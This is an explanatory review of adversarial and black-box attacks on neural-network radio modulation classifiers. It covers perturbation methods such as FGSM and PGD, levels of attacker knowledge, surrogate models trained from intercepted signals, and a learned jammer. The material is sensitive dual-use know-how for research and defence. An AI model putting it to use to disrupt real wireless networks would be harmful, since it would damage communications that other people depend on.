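# Black-box and transfer attacks on unknown wireless signal classifiers

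## Signal classifiers and the perturbations that fool them

A signal classifier is a program that identifies the type of a received radio signal from a short stretch of it. Since 2016 researchers have built many such programs as neural networks, and since 2018 others have shown that a weak, carefully shaped interfering signal, called a perturbation, can make those networks misclassify signals. The most damaging attacks assume that the attacker knows everything about the network at the receiver (the target classifier), including its weights. A black-box attack does not require the weights. The attacker can craft the perturbation on its own network and hope that it also fools the target, or send signals to the target and adjust them based on its responses.

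### From radio wave to label

A radio transmitter sends information by altering a steady wave, called the carrier, and the scheme for altering it is called modulation. The transmitter can vary the wave's strength, its frequency, its phase (its position in its cycle at a given moment), or a combination of these. In digital schemes, the transmitter chooses from a fixed set of states and holds each one for a brief period called a symbol. BPSK uses two opposite phases, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of strength and phase and carries four. In analog schemes such as AM and FM, a signal such as voice or music varies the carrier continuously.

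The receiver stores the incoming signal as I/Q samples. It compares the wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency and, at regular intervals, records an in-phase value, I, from the cosine and a quadrature value, Q, from the sine. ITU (2018), the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines I/Q data as a sequence of these value pairs, with no physical units. When a pair is plotted as a point, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, its distance from the centre is the signal's strength and its angle is the signal's phase. A perfect QPSK signal gives four points at the corners of a square, and a perfect 16-QAM signal gives a four-by-four grid.

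In real signals, noise scatters the points, a mismatch between the two radios' oscillators rotates the whole pattern, and echoes off buildings add delayed copies of the signal. Engineers used to handle this with either statistical tests that require knowledge of the channel in advance or hand-designed summary statistics. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) instead fed the raw I/Q samples to a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. They cut the signal into windows of 128 samples, and the network classifies each window using only those samples. At about a million samples a second, a window lasts roughly 128 microseconds and holds 8 to 16 symbols. The input is a grid of two rows (I and Q) by 128 columns, and the output is one score per modulation, with the highest score taken as the answer. Training adjusts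 the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct modulation gets a low score.

Signal classifiers have several kinds of user. In dynamic spectrum access, a radio without its own licence looks for gaps in a band and needs to recognise the licensed users it must avoid. Regulators look for sources of interference. In signals intelligence, an eavesdropper has to find a signal in the spectrum, isolate it in time and frequency, and identify its modulation before extracting the bits. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) uses this process as its setting. A jammer wants to know what signal it is jamming, and *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists the choice of interference method among the military uses. The "attacker" may therefore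 be someone disrupting a civilian network or a transmitter trying to keep an eavesdropper from reading its traffic, and Flowers and colleagues deliberately took neither side.

### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from one dataset and one small network. O'Shea and West simulated the dataset with GNU Radio, an open-source radio toolkit (*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, 2016). They modulated an episode of the podcast *Serial* for the analog signals and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, scrambling the digital data so that all symbols were equally likely. They passed the signals through a simulated channel with drifting clocks, fading and noise, cut them into windows of 128 I/Q pairs, and scaled each window to the same total energy.

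The RML2016.10a dataset holds 220,000 windows, with 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). Eight of the modulations are digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM, PAM4, GFSK and CPFSK) and three are analog (AM-DSB, AM-SSB and WBFM). SNR is given in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, so 0 dB means the signal and noise have equal power and every additional 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. The SNRs run from -20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, to 18 dB, where the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise.

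O'Shea and West published the classifier VT-CNN2 alongside RML2016.10a. It has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 80 filters, then a layer of 256 units and an output layer with one score per modulation. The first layer filters I and Q separately and the second combines them. O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4% accuracy for it in 2016 on an earlier dataset. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained a variant that averaged 58.6% on RML2016.10a. The noise is stronger than the signal at half of the noise levels in that average, and random guessing would score 9%.

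Researchers use the pair mostly for practical reasons. Sadeghi and Larsson, who were the first to attack a modulation classifier in this way, chose it in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) because anyone could download the data and the code. The survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that most research in the field used RML2016.10a, and cited its moderate size and familiar modulations. In principle, a shared benchmark also makes attacks comparable.

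Studies that use the same dataset also share its defects. Maroto and colleagues noted that the windows are too short for some of the statistics that separate modulations, and that the AM-SSB windows contain only noise. Pauses in the source podcast leave stretches of bare carrier, on which WBFM and AM-DSB look the same. These defects matter for attacks because a classifier that is already unsure is easier to fool. Lin and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed at 60% or more for 16-QAM, 64-QAM and WBFM, on which the network had low confidence, and never exceeded 40% for AM-SSB, PAM4 and GFSK.

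Classifiers have advanced less than one might expect. The model in *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) runs several copies of the window at different time resolutions through small subnetworks, weights the results according to the input, and passes them to a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. On RML2016.10a it averages 63.74% accuracy and peaks at 93.50% at the best noise level, against averages of 57.08% for a ResNet (a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections) and 60.99% for MCLDNN, a convolutional and recurrent hybrid. At 12 dB it still gets fewer than half of the WBFM windows right. Researchers now also use RML2018.01A, which has 24 modulations and windows of 1,024 samples. *TorchSig 2.0* (2025) describes a practical toolkit in which an image detector finds signals in a picture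 of the spectrum and a separate transformer names the modulation. DeepSig, which distributes the RadioML datasets, now offers them for historical and educational use and advises researchers to build new ones from real data.

### Finding a perturbation

Write $x$ for a window, which in RML2016.10a is a list of 256 numbers, and $r$ for the perturbation. The classifier receives $x + r$. Sadeghi and Larsson state the attacker's problem as a search for the weakest signal that changes the label $\hat{l}$:

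$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{l}(x+r) \neq \hat{l}(x)$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the entries of $r$. Its square is the perturbation's energy, which is why this measure suits radio. The other common version fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and does as much harm as possible within it, where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the true modulation:

$$\max_r L(x+r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

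With $p = 2$ the budget limits total energy, and with $p = \infty$ it limits how far any single number may move. In both versions above, the attacker succeeds with any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give a particular wrong answer, such as AM-DSB for a QPSK signal.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a realistic network, so attackers approximate, and nearly all of them use the gradient. For each of the 256 input numbers, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The software that trains a network can compute it in a single backward pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images, uses only the gradient's signs:

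$$r = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The method changes every number in the input by exactly $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. It treats the loss as linear around $x$, so it needs little computation but becomes less accurate as $\epsilon$ grows. In a BPSK signal whose Q samples were almost zero, Flowers and colleagues could see the perturbation as a row of square steps in those samples.

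The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, clips the total perturbation so that the signal stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but can start from a random point within that limit. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds accumulated earlier gradients to each step, which keeps the direction steadier. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the signal, steps towards the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as an optimisation that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. All five attacks are still standard tests, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to test their defence for a ResNet in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*.

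These methods usually need a gradient, so the attacker must have the network's weights. They also need the exact window $x$. A universal perturbation removes the second requirement because it is a single fixed $r$ that changes the classifier's prediction on most windows, whatever the transmitter is sending. Sadeghi and Larsson introduced universal perturbations to modulation classification, and also used one to attack a network without looking at its weights.

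### Measuring strength

How strong is a perturbation? Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two ratios. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the perturbation's power with the signal's, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares it with the noise. In decibels the three ratios fit together simply:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \mathrm{PSR} + \mathrm{SNR}$$

At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of -10 dB, a signal with 100 units of power comes with 10 units of noise and 10 units of perturbation. The perturbation is as strong as the noise, so the PNR is 0 dB. At the same PSR but an SNR of 18 dB, the PNR would be 8 dB, and the perturbation would have about six times the power of the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson consider a perturbation close to imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or lower. Their white-box attack, which used full knowledge of VT-CNN2, could cause complete misclassification at a PNR of about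 0 dB for all three SNRs they tried.

Some authors turn the ratio upside down and speak of a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, which is a PSR of -20 dB. That is harmless. The budget $\epsilon$ is more treacherous, because it is an absolute amount and the signals do not share a common scale. FGSM shifts both I and Q by $\epsilon$, so its power is $2\epsilon^2$ per sample, and if the signal's average power per sample is $P$ then

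$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{2\epsilon^2}{P}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the PSR is about -37 dB against a signal with $P = 1$. If the same signal is recorded at a tenth of the amplitude, $P$ falls to 0.01 and the PSR rises to -17 dB, which means the perturbation has a hundred times more power relative to the signal. Even a uniform scaling rule does not help when windows differ in length. Wang and colleagues scale every window to unit energy, which leaves a 1,024-sample window with an eighth of the power per sample of a 128-sample one.

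Published values of $\epsilon$ can be misleading to compare. Lin and colleagues reported that VT-CNN2's accuracy fell by 50% at $\epsilon = 0.001$. Flowers and colleagues needed about 0.079 to push a very similar network below random guessing on the same dataset, with signals scaled to an energy of 1 per symbol, which corresponds to a PSR of -10 dB. Liu and colleagues trained their baseline defence at 0.16 on RML2018.01A. These figures can't be used to rank the three attacks by strength. Maroto and colleagues argued for a power ratio because I/Q signals can differ greatly in power.

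### Beating plain noise

Any interference lowers a classifier's accuracy if it is strong enough, so a drop in accuracy alone proves little about an attack. The perturbation should be compared with random noise of equal power. If it does not reduce accuracy more than the noise does, the attack has no advantage over ordinary jamming.

A simple calculation suggests that a well-aimed perturbation should do far more damage than random noise of equal power. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, a perturbation aligned with the weights would change every term in the same direction. With random noise most of the changes would cancel, so the typical change in the score would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For 256 inputs that factor is 16, so the noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to do the same damage. Real networks are not weighted sums, and the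 measured advantage varies widely. Maroto and colleagues found that noise needed about 28 dB more power than FGSM for a similar loss of accuracy on the cleanest windows of RML2016.10a. Flowers and colleagues found an advantage of 8 dB at the point where the classifier drops to random guessing. Reaching that point takes a large perturbation, for which FGSM's linear approximation is probably inaccurate.

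The same calculation implies that longer windows help the attacker, since $n$ grows. Flowers and colleagues tested this by training three copies of one network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest window gave the best accuracy without an attack, but once the PSR rose above -15 dB the order reversed and the shortest did best. Results from Maroto and colleagues fit this pattern. PGD at a PSR of -20 dB cut the accuracy of their VT-CNN2 variant from 58.6% to 32.5% on RML2016.10a, but from 45.2% to 5.1% on RML2018.01A, which has 1,024-sample windows. RML2018.01A also has more than twice as many modulations, so window length may not be the only cause.

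## What the attacker does not know

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker had the target classifier's weights and the exact window it was about to classify. An attacker outside the laboratory may lack both, along with several other things. Authors use "black-box" for many of these situations, so two black-box attacks may have little in common, and a success rate means little without knowing what the attacker knew and could access.

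### The separate unknowns

Sadeghi and Larsson named three assumptions behind their white-box attack, each of which can be divided further. They assumed that the attacker knows the exact input, aligns its perturbation in time with the transmitter's signal, and knows the network perfectly.

An attacker may not know a network's weights, its architecture (the type, number, size and order of its layers), its training data, or its training procedure, including any defence built into it. For practical purposes, an attacker who has the weights also has the architecture. Knowing the architecture does not reveal the weights, because training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same data end with different weights.

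The set of labels and the input representation get less attention, and experimenters often give the attacker both without saying so. For their black-box attack, Sadeghi and Larsson crafted the perturbation on a substitute network with 256 inputs and 11 outputs. These match the input size and number of modulations of VT-CNN2, so their attacker already had both. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, studied networks that identify individual transmitters from small hardware flaws. The labels there are particular devices, and the attacker may have to train on other devices that use the same radio protocol. Their receiver also synchronises the signal, normalises it, corrects its frequency, extracts the preamble (the fixed opening of a packet) and converts the result into another form before the network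 receives it. An attacker who does not know these steps cannot work out what a transmitted perturbation will look like at the network's input.

The remaining unknowns concern the path through the air. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, write the signal that reaches the target as

$$x_d^* = H_{td}\,x_t + H_{ad}\,\eta(\tau) + n_d$$

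Here $x_t$ is the transmitted signal, $\eta$ is the perturbation and $n_d$ is the noise in the target's receiver. $H_{td}$ is the channel from the transmitter to the target, and $H_{ad}$ is the channel from the attacker to the target. A channel changes a signal's strength and phase. $\tau$ is the time lag between the signal and the perturbation.

To compute a gradient at the right point, the attacker needs the signal as the target receives it, $H_{td}\,x_t + n_d$. Its own antenna receives a different signal because the channel from the transmitter and the noise are both different. The attacker also needs $H_{ad}$ to predict how the perturbation will arrive, and $\tau$ to align it with the signal. It can have partial knowledge of each of these. For example, it might know how the channel usually behaves in a city but not its current value.

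The last item is feedback, meaning any sign of how the target classified a signal. It could be a full list of scores, only a label, or a change in the receiver's behaviour.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Definitions of a white-box attacker agree that it has the target's weights and can therefore compute its gradient, but some add to this. Lin and colleagues include the input samples and training methods, and Zhang and colleagues include the training data. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) includes the signal at the receiver and the channel from the attacker.

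The boundary between black-box and white-box attacks is less clear. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) considers a transmitter that alters its own signal so that an intruder cannot identify the modulation. It defines a white-box attack as one with access to the function that produces the intruder's logits, the raw scores that determine the label. Lin and colleagues count an attacker who knows the output label and its confidence as black-box. An attacker who has the function can differentiate it, whereas one who sees only its outputs has to estimate the gradient or do without it.

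"Grey-box" means partial knowledge, and Ma and colleagues split it into two cases. In GB1, the attacker knows the model but not the dataset. In GB2, the attacker knows the dataset but not the model's structure.

A black-box attacker does not know the classifier's weights, but definitions differ on what else the attacker knows. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) has the strictest definition, reserving the term for an attacker with no knowledge of the system. Flowers and colleagues, describing Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, define a black-box attacker as one with full access to the training set but no knowledge of the architecture or weights. Ma and colleagues call an attack with that same knowledge grey-box.

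Kim and colleagues justify their black-box attack on the grounds that perturbations can transfer between different architectures. In their simulation, however, the substitute had the target's architecture and differed only in its training. In a longer study, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) train the substitute on a different training set and, in a second test, also give it one extra hidden layer. Their attacker also knows less, because they remove the white-box assumptions one at a time, first the exact input, then the exact channel, then the network. The black-box attacker lacks all three and has only some example signals and the channel's statistical distribution.

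Other definitions give the attacker feedback. In Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019), *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, the attacker acts as an ordinary user, submits signals and gets labels back. The submitted signals were a tenth of the RML2016.10a test windows, so this attacker also had signals of exactly the kind the target handles. Lin and colleagues define an attacker who receives confidence scores as well as labels, although the substitute in their experiment learned from labels alone. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, the attacker trains its substitute on input-output pairs it has observed.

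*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on a learned receiver that decodes messages directly instead of naming modulations. It has the newest definition of a black-box attacker, one who doesn't know the target's architecture or weights and sees none of its outputs. The attacker evolves perturbations for several substitute networks at the same time, then combines them into one perturbation and sends it to the target.

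### Levels A1 to A4

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by considering different levels of attacker knowledge about the network. They attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a and four protocol classifiers that tell Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals apart. Three of the four are recurrent networks (RNNs), which process samples in sequence and keep a memory of earlier ones, and the fourth is a convolutional network (CNN).

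At level A1, the attacker knows every design choice, such as the type of network, the number of units and the activation functions, but not the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by training the same network twice from different random seeds. At A2, the attacker knows the number, types and order of the layers, but not the number of filters or units in each. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by swapping the filter counts of the first two layers in the attacker's network. At A3, the attacker knows only whether the target is a CNN or an RNN, and its own network has, for example, two recurrent layers where the target has three. At A4, the attacker knows nothing about the network, so it might craft perturbations on an RNN to attack a CNN, or the reverse.

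In all four cases the attacker still has the target's training data. In a fifth case, Atr, the attacker lacks this data and trains on signals received through its own channel, which differ from the target's training signals. On RML2016.10a, perturbations from each of the first four cases did more damage than noise of equal power, though A3 and A4 were clearly weaker.

The table puts these cases beside the black-box definitions. No attacker in it has the weights.

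| Case | Architecture | Training data | Answers from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, A1 | Known | Known | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, A2 | Number, types and order of layers | Known | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, A3 | CNN or RNN | Known | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, A4 | Unknown | Known | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, Atr | Known | Different data | None |
| "Black-box", Flowers and colleagues | Unknown | Known | None |
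| "Black-box", Kim and colleagues, main test | Known | Different data | None |
| "Black-box", Usama and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown, but windows from the same dataset | Labels |
| "Black-box", Lin and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown, but a small sample of its own | Labels and confidence |
| "Black-box", Ma and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown, data from surrogate devices | None |

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the definition from Flowers and colleagues matches A4, and the main test from Kim and colleagues matches Atr. The two attacks are both called "black-box" but fall in different parts of the scheme, and in both the attacker has some knowledge.

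### Ordering the cases

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a review of attacks on image classifiers, gives a way to tell when two kinds of attacker knowledge can be ranked, such as having the training set and being able to ask for labels. It treats each piece of knowledge as an oracle that returns that information on request. Oracle A dominates oracle B if an efficient algorithm can compute B's output from A's.

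One piece of information about a classifier dominates another if an attacker who has the first can compute the second. Weights dominate scores because the attacker can run the network on any input, and scores dominate labels because the highest score gives the label. Weights also dominate the exact architecture, which dominates any list of candidates that includes it. A short list dominates a longer one that contains it. Neither scores nor architecture dominates the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum build separate orderings for information about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. In the data category, the attacker may hold the training set, further samples from the same distribution, unrelated samples, or any combination of these.

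Levels A1 to A4 fit this scheme well. A1 is the exact architecture. A2 amounts to a list of every network with the target's sequence of layers, A3 to a list of every network of its type, and A4 to a list of every network. Each list contains the one before it, so the levels form a true ranking. Lin and colleagues' attacker likewise ranks above that of Usama and colleagues on feedback, because their definition includes confidence scores.

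Most other pairs of attackers in the table can't be ranked. The attacker defined by Flowers and colleagues has training data but gets no answers from the classifier, while the one in Usama and colleagues gets answers but has no training set, so neither is "more black-box" than the other. Even two attackers with the same kind of feedback may differ greatly, because the score and label oracles also limit the number of queries, and ten labels are much less useful than a million.

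The framework also shows how much information a black-box attacker can be given without comment. Fenaux and Kerschbaum re-describe three attacks from the original work on PGD, all labeled "black-box". In all three, the attacker had the target's training data and original training procedure, and in two it also had the architecture.

Those extras can help the attacker a lot. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks on undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Three transfer attacks that used the training data and the training procedure, but only a guess at the architecture, had average success rates of 72%, 80% and 93%. Attacks that used the weights succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different perturbation limits, and because they set aside a fourth transfer attack that succeeded only 19% of the time on the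 one network with a result. Still, it is a good reason to check where the attacker's training signals came from in any radio experiment.

Because the framework deals with images, it assumes that the attacker hands the finished input to the classifier, and it doesn't account for a channel or a time lag. The same rule can be extended to both. Knowing the exact channel dominates knowing a list of possible channels, and knowing the exact received window dominates having a collection of typical ones. But the rule cannot weigh one kind of ignorance against another. Kim and colleagues' attacker knows the architecture but not the channel, while Flowers and colleagues' definition doesn't mention the channel.

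### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker launches them, which largely determines what the attacker must know about the path. The equation for the received signal shows how.

With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation to the classifier's input inside the receiver's processing chain. Nothing distorts it on the way, so $H_{ad}$ drops out and $\tau$ is zero. The perturbation is never transmitted, so the transmitter's intended partner notices nothing. Flowers and colleagues consider this setting useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weakness but less realistic, since the attacker must already have compromised the receiver.

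In what Flowers and colleagues call self protect, a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna, so they stay aligned and pass through the same channel, which makes $H_{ad}$ equal to $H_{td}$. The transmitter also knows exactly what it sent. It does not know how the eavesdropper's noise, sampling times and frequency offset will alter the received signal, so a perturbation barely strong enough to change the label may fail. The perturbation also reaches the intended receiver and can corrupt the message, so Flowers and colleagues judge success by that receiver's bit error rate as well as the eavesdropper's accuracy.

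In a cover attack, a separate emitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper. One emitter could protect several small, cheap transmitters that have no power to spare. The attacker then knows neither $H_{ad}$ nor $\tau$, so the perturbation has to work at any time shift. Flowers and colleagues left this case to future work.

An attacker may know what signal the classifier should receive but be unable to deliver it. An attacker who knows where the receiver is can point a directional antenna at it. The receiver's filters may remove parts of the perturbation that fall outside the signal's band, and the attacker's amplifier may distort the rest.

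An experiment may add the perturbation at a different point from the one its described threat implies. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker that transmits, and they shift its perturbation randomly in time, which makes it resemble a cover attack. But they put no channel on the perturbation, so Flowers and colleagues class the attack as direct access. Ma and colleagues also add their perturbations directly to the classifier's input, deliberately, to represent the worst case. Taken literally, a black-box attack with direct access describes an intruder who controls the receiver's processing up to the classifier but cannot read the classifier itself. This threat is odd, but the experiment is sensible because any loss of effect must come from the difference between the attacker's substitute network and the target. Kim and colleagues come closer to a cover attack by using a separate emitter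 and a fading channel, but they assume that the perturbation arrives in step with the signal.

### Three hard cases

If the target's owner trained it on the public dataset RML2016.10a, the attacker can get the same labels, window length and signal scaling. If the owner also used VT-CNN2, whose design is public, the attacker lacks only the weights and is at level A1. Under Flowers and colleagues' definition, an attacker with the dataset is still black-box if it does not know the architecture, but under the strict definition it is not. The attacker lacks the weights either way, so "black-box" is defensible, but this attacker is very well informed. It is also the usual attacker in modulation experiments. Sadeghi and Larsson, Usama and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all drew both the attacker's and the target's signals from RML2016.10a. If the owner instead collects new training signals,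 as DeepSig now advises, the attacker has at best signals that resemble the training set.

An attacker who captures a receiver and can read the network out of its memory has the weights, so the attack is white-box. An attacker who can only operate the device can still query it for as long as they like without the owner noticing. *DeepGuard* (2025), a defence against eavesdropping on systems in which a neural network turns images directly into radio signals, treats a similar case as black-box. Its eavesdropper acquires a transmitter, feeds it images, records the signals it sends and trains a decoder on the recordings. She never sees inside the network, but she is in a far better position than someone with only an antenna.

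An attacker who captures a receiver and copies all of its classifier's weights still does not know the channel to the target receiver, which is in a different place and has its own noise. This attacker is white-box by Flowers and colleagues' definition but not by Kim and colleagues' definition, which also requires knowledge of the received signal and the channel.

An attacker may also see nothing except whether the target transmits. Flowers and colleagues mention observable transmissions as one source of an oracle, and Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) study such a case in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*. Their target listens for a background emitter and transmits only when its classifier outputs "noise". The classifier has just two labels, so the attacker can infer which one it chose from whether the target transmits.

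This feedback is still weaker than what Usama and colleagues allow. The attacker cannot choose the input, which comes from the background emitter, and it receives that signal through a different channel from the target's. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker always infers the label correctly and knows the channel to the target. They also assume at first that it has the exact signal the target receives, and later replace this with the attacker's own copy. A classifier with eleven labels would reveal less, since several modulations may lead to the same action, and an eavesdropper that never transmits would reveal nothing this way.

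## Building a surrogate model from intercepted signals

FGSM, PGD and other gradient methods need a network whose weights the attacker can read. An attacker without the target's weights can train a surrogate model, a network that does the same task, and compute gradients on that. Training requires signals and a label for each one. Signals are easy to get because anyone in range can record a radio transmission. Labels are harder to get, and published attacks differ most in where the attacker finds them.

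### From a recording to a surrogate

The attacker records a band, locates a signal in time and frequency, filters out everything else and stores the I/Q samples. It then cuts them into windows and scales them, copying the target's window length and scaling rule if it knows them. One second of signal sampled at 1 MHz yields about 7,800 windows of 128 samples, but they are very alike because they share a modulation, a transmitter, a channel and roughly the same noise level. To match the range of modulations and noise levels in the RML2016.10a dataset, the attacker would have to record many transmissions. It can imitate weaker signals by adding noise to a clean recording, but it cannot remove the noise from a poor recording.

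The attacker then labels the windows, picks an architecture and trains the surrogate like any other classifier, until its loss on the labelled windows is small. Finally, it runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting perturbation to the target.

The labels can come from four places:

| Source of labels | What the attacker needs | What a label records | How labels mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
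| The target's answers | A way to submit inputs and read the results | The target's decision | Noise and the channel change the input on its way to the target |
| The target's visible behaviour | An action that depends on the decision, and a clear view of it | The target's action | The action has other causes as well |
| The attacker's own analysis | Good reception and a reliable way to identify signals | The attacker's judgement of the signal | The attacker confuses similar modulations |
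| Simulated or public data | Knowledge of the signal types the target handles | The true modulation | The labels are right but the signals are unrealistic |

Labels taken from the target's answers or behaviour reflect its decisions, including its mistakes, while labels from analysis or a dataset describe the signal itself. The two kinds of label hardly differ when the target is nearly always right, but they differ a lot for modulation classifiers on RML2016.10a, which are right only about 60% of the time, averaged over all noise levels.

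### Labels from the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed on images how to train a surrogate from a small number of labels. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier, hosted online by the company MetaMind, that returned a label but no scores for any image they submitted. They had the target label 150 images and trained a first surrogate on them. They then used that surrogate to generate new images, had the target label those, trained again from scratch, and repeated the process.

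Generating the new inputs is the clever part, and they named it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If $S_\rho$ is the set of inputs after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

$F$ is the surrogate, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is a table of how fast each of the surrogate's output scores changes with each input number. For a modulation classifier on RML2016.10a, it would have 11 rows and 256 columns. The method takes the row for the target's label and moves each input number up or down by $\lambda$, depending on the sign of the corresponding entry.

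Each round keeps the old inputs and adds one shifted copy of each, so the set doubles. An attacker who starts with 150 windows has 9,600 after six rounds, and the target must label all of them. Starting with $n$ inputs and running $\rho$ rounds requires $n \cdot 2^\rho$ labels.

The method requests labels for inputs shifted in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes most, since the attacker learns little from labels where the output barely changes. Papernot and colleagues also tried submitting random noise, and their surrogates failed to learn from it, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. Noise would probably be just as useless against a modulation classifier. A network trained on RML2016.10a, where the AM-SSB windows are pure noise, is likely to label any noise AM-SSB.

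A step raises the surrogate's score for the target's label when $\lambda$ is positive and lowers it when $\lambda$ is negative. Papernot and colleagues got a closer copy of the target when they switched the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. To slow the doubling, they also tried shifting only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds, which reduces the number of labels needed to $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With 150 starting windows, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds need 2,400 labels instead of 9,600.

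At a million samples a second, 9,600 windows amount to only about 1.2 seconds of signal. It is harder to make the target classify exactly those windows and to see each answer. An ordinary BPSK or QPSK transmitter would not produce a window that the Jacobian step has shifted, and the channel would alter the window again on its way to the receiver. An attacker who can upload files to an online classifier, or feed samples into their own copy of the device, avoids both problems. *Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* (2022) applies this method to modulation classifiers, using training signals that the attacker generates and the target labels. Its attack also tests each perturbed signal on the surrogate before sending it, and the paper reports that transfer rose by more than 20% compared with related attacks.

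### Labels from the target's behaviour

An attacker cannot query most wireless targets, but can observe the effects of some targets' decisions. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) simulated a transmitter that shares a channel with another user. In each time slot, the transmitter's neural network uses the last ten received-power readings to decide whether the channel is idle. If so, the transmitter sends a packet, and the receiver returns a short acknowledgement if the packet arrives intact. A nearby jammer records its own last ten power readings and whether an acknowledgement follows. The jammer only needs to detect the acknowledgement, not decode it.

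The jammer collected 1,000 of these examples, using half to train its network and half to test it. Over 500 slots, it failed to predict 16 of the 383 packets that would have got through without jamming, and it raised 17 false alarms. The transmitter's throughput fell from 0.766 packets per slot to 0.050. A jammer that reacted only to the power in the current slot, with the best threshold, left a throughput of 0.140, and one that jammed at random half the time left 0.383.

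The jammer's network predicts whether a packet will get through, so it is not a copy of the transmitter's, which classifies the channel as idle or busy. Erpek and colleagues point out that the usual method of submitting samples and training on the answers doesn't work here, because the two radios are in different places and never receive the same readings. Acknowledgements accurately label whether a packet got through, but they are less accurate as labels for whether the channel was idle. Even without a jammer, 17 of the transmitter's 400 packets failed on an idle channel because of random channel conditions. An attacker who wanted to copy the transmitter's classifier would have to treat acknowledgements as labels for "idle" and "busy", which would mislabel about 4% of the transmissions.

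Listening also takes time, since each slot gives one label. To shorten the listening period, Erpek and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one half is trained to produce samples that the other half classifies as real, on a small number of real readings. They added its output to the jammer's training set. The jammer's rate of missed packets was then within 0.19% of the rate after a longer period of listening, and its false alarm rate was within 3.14%.

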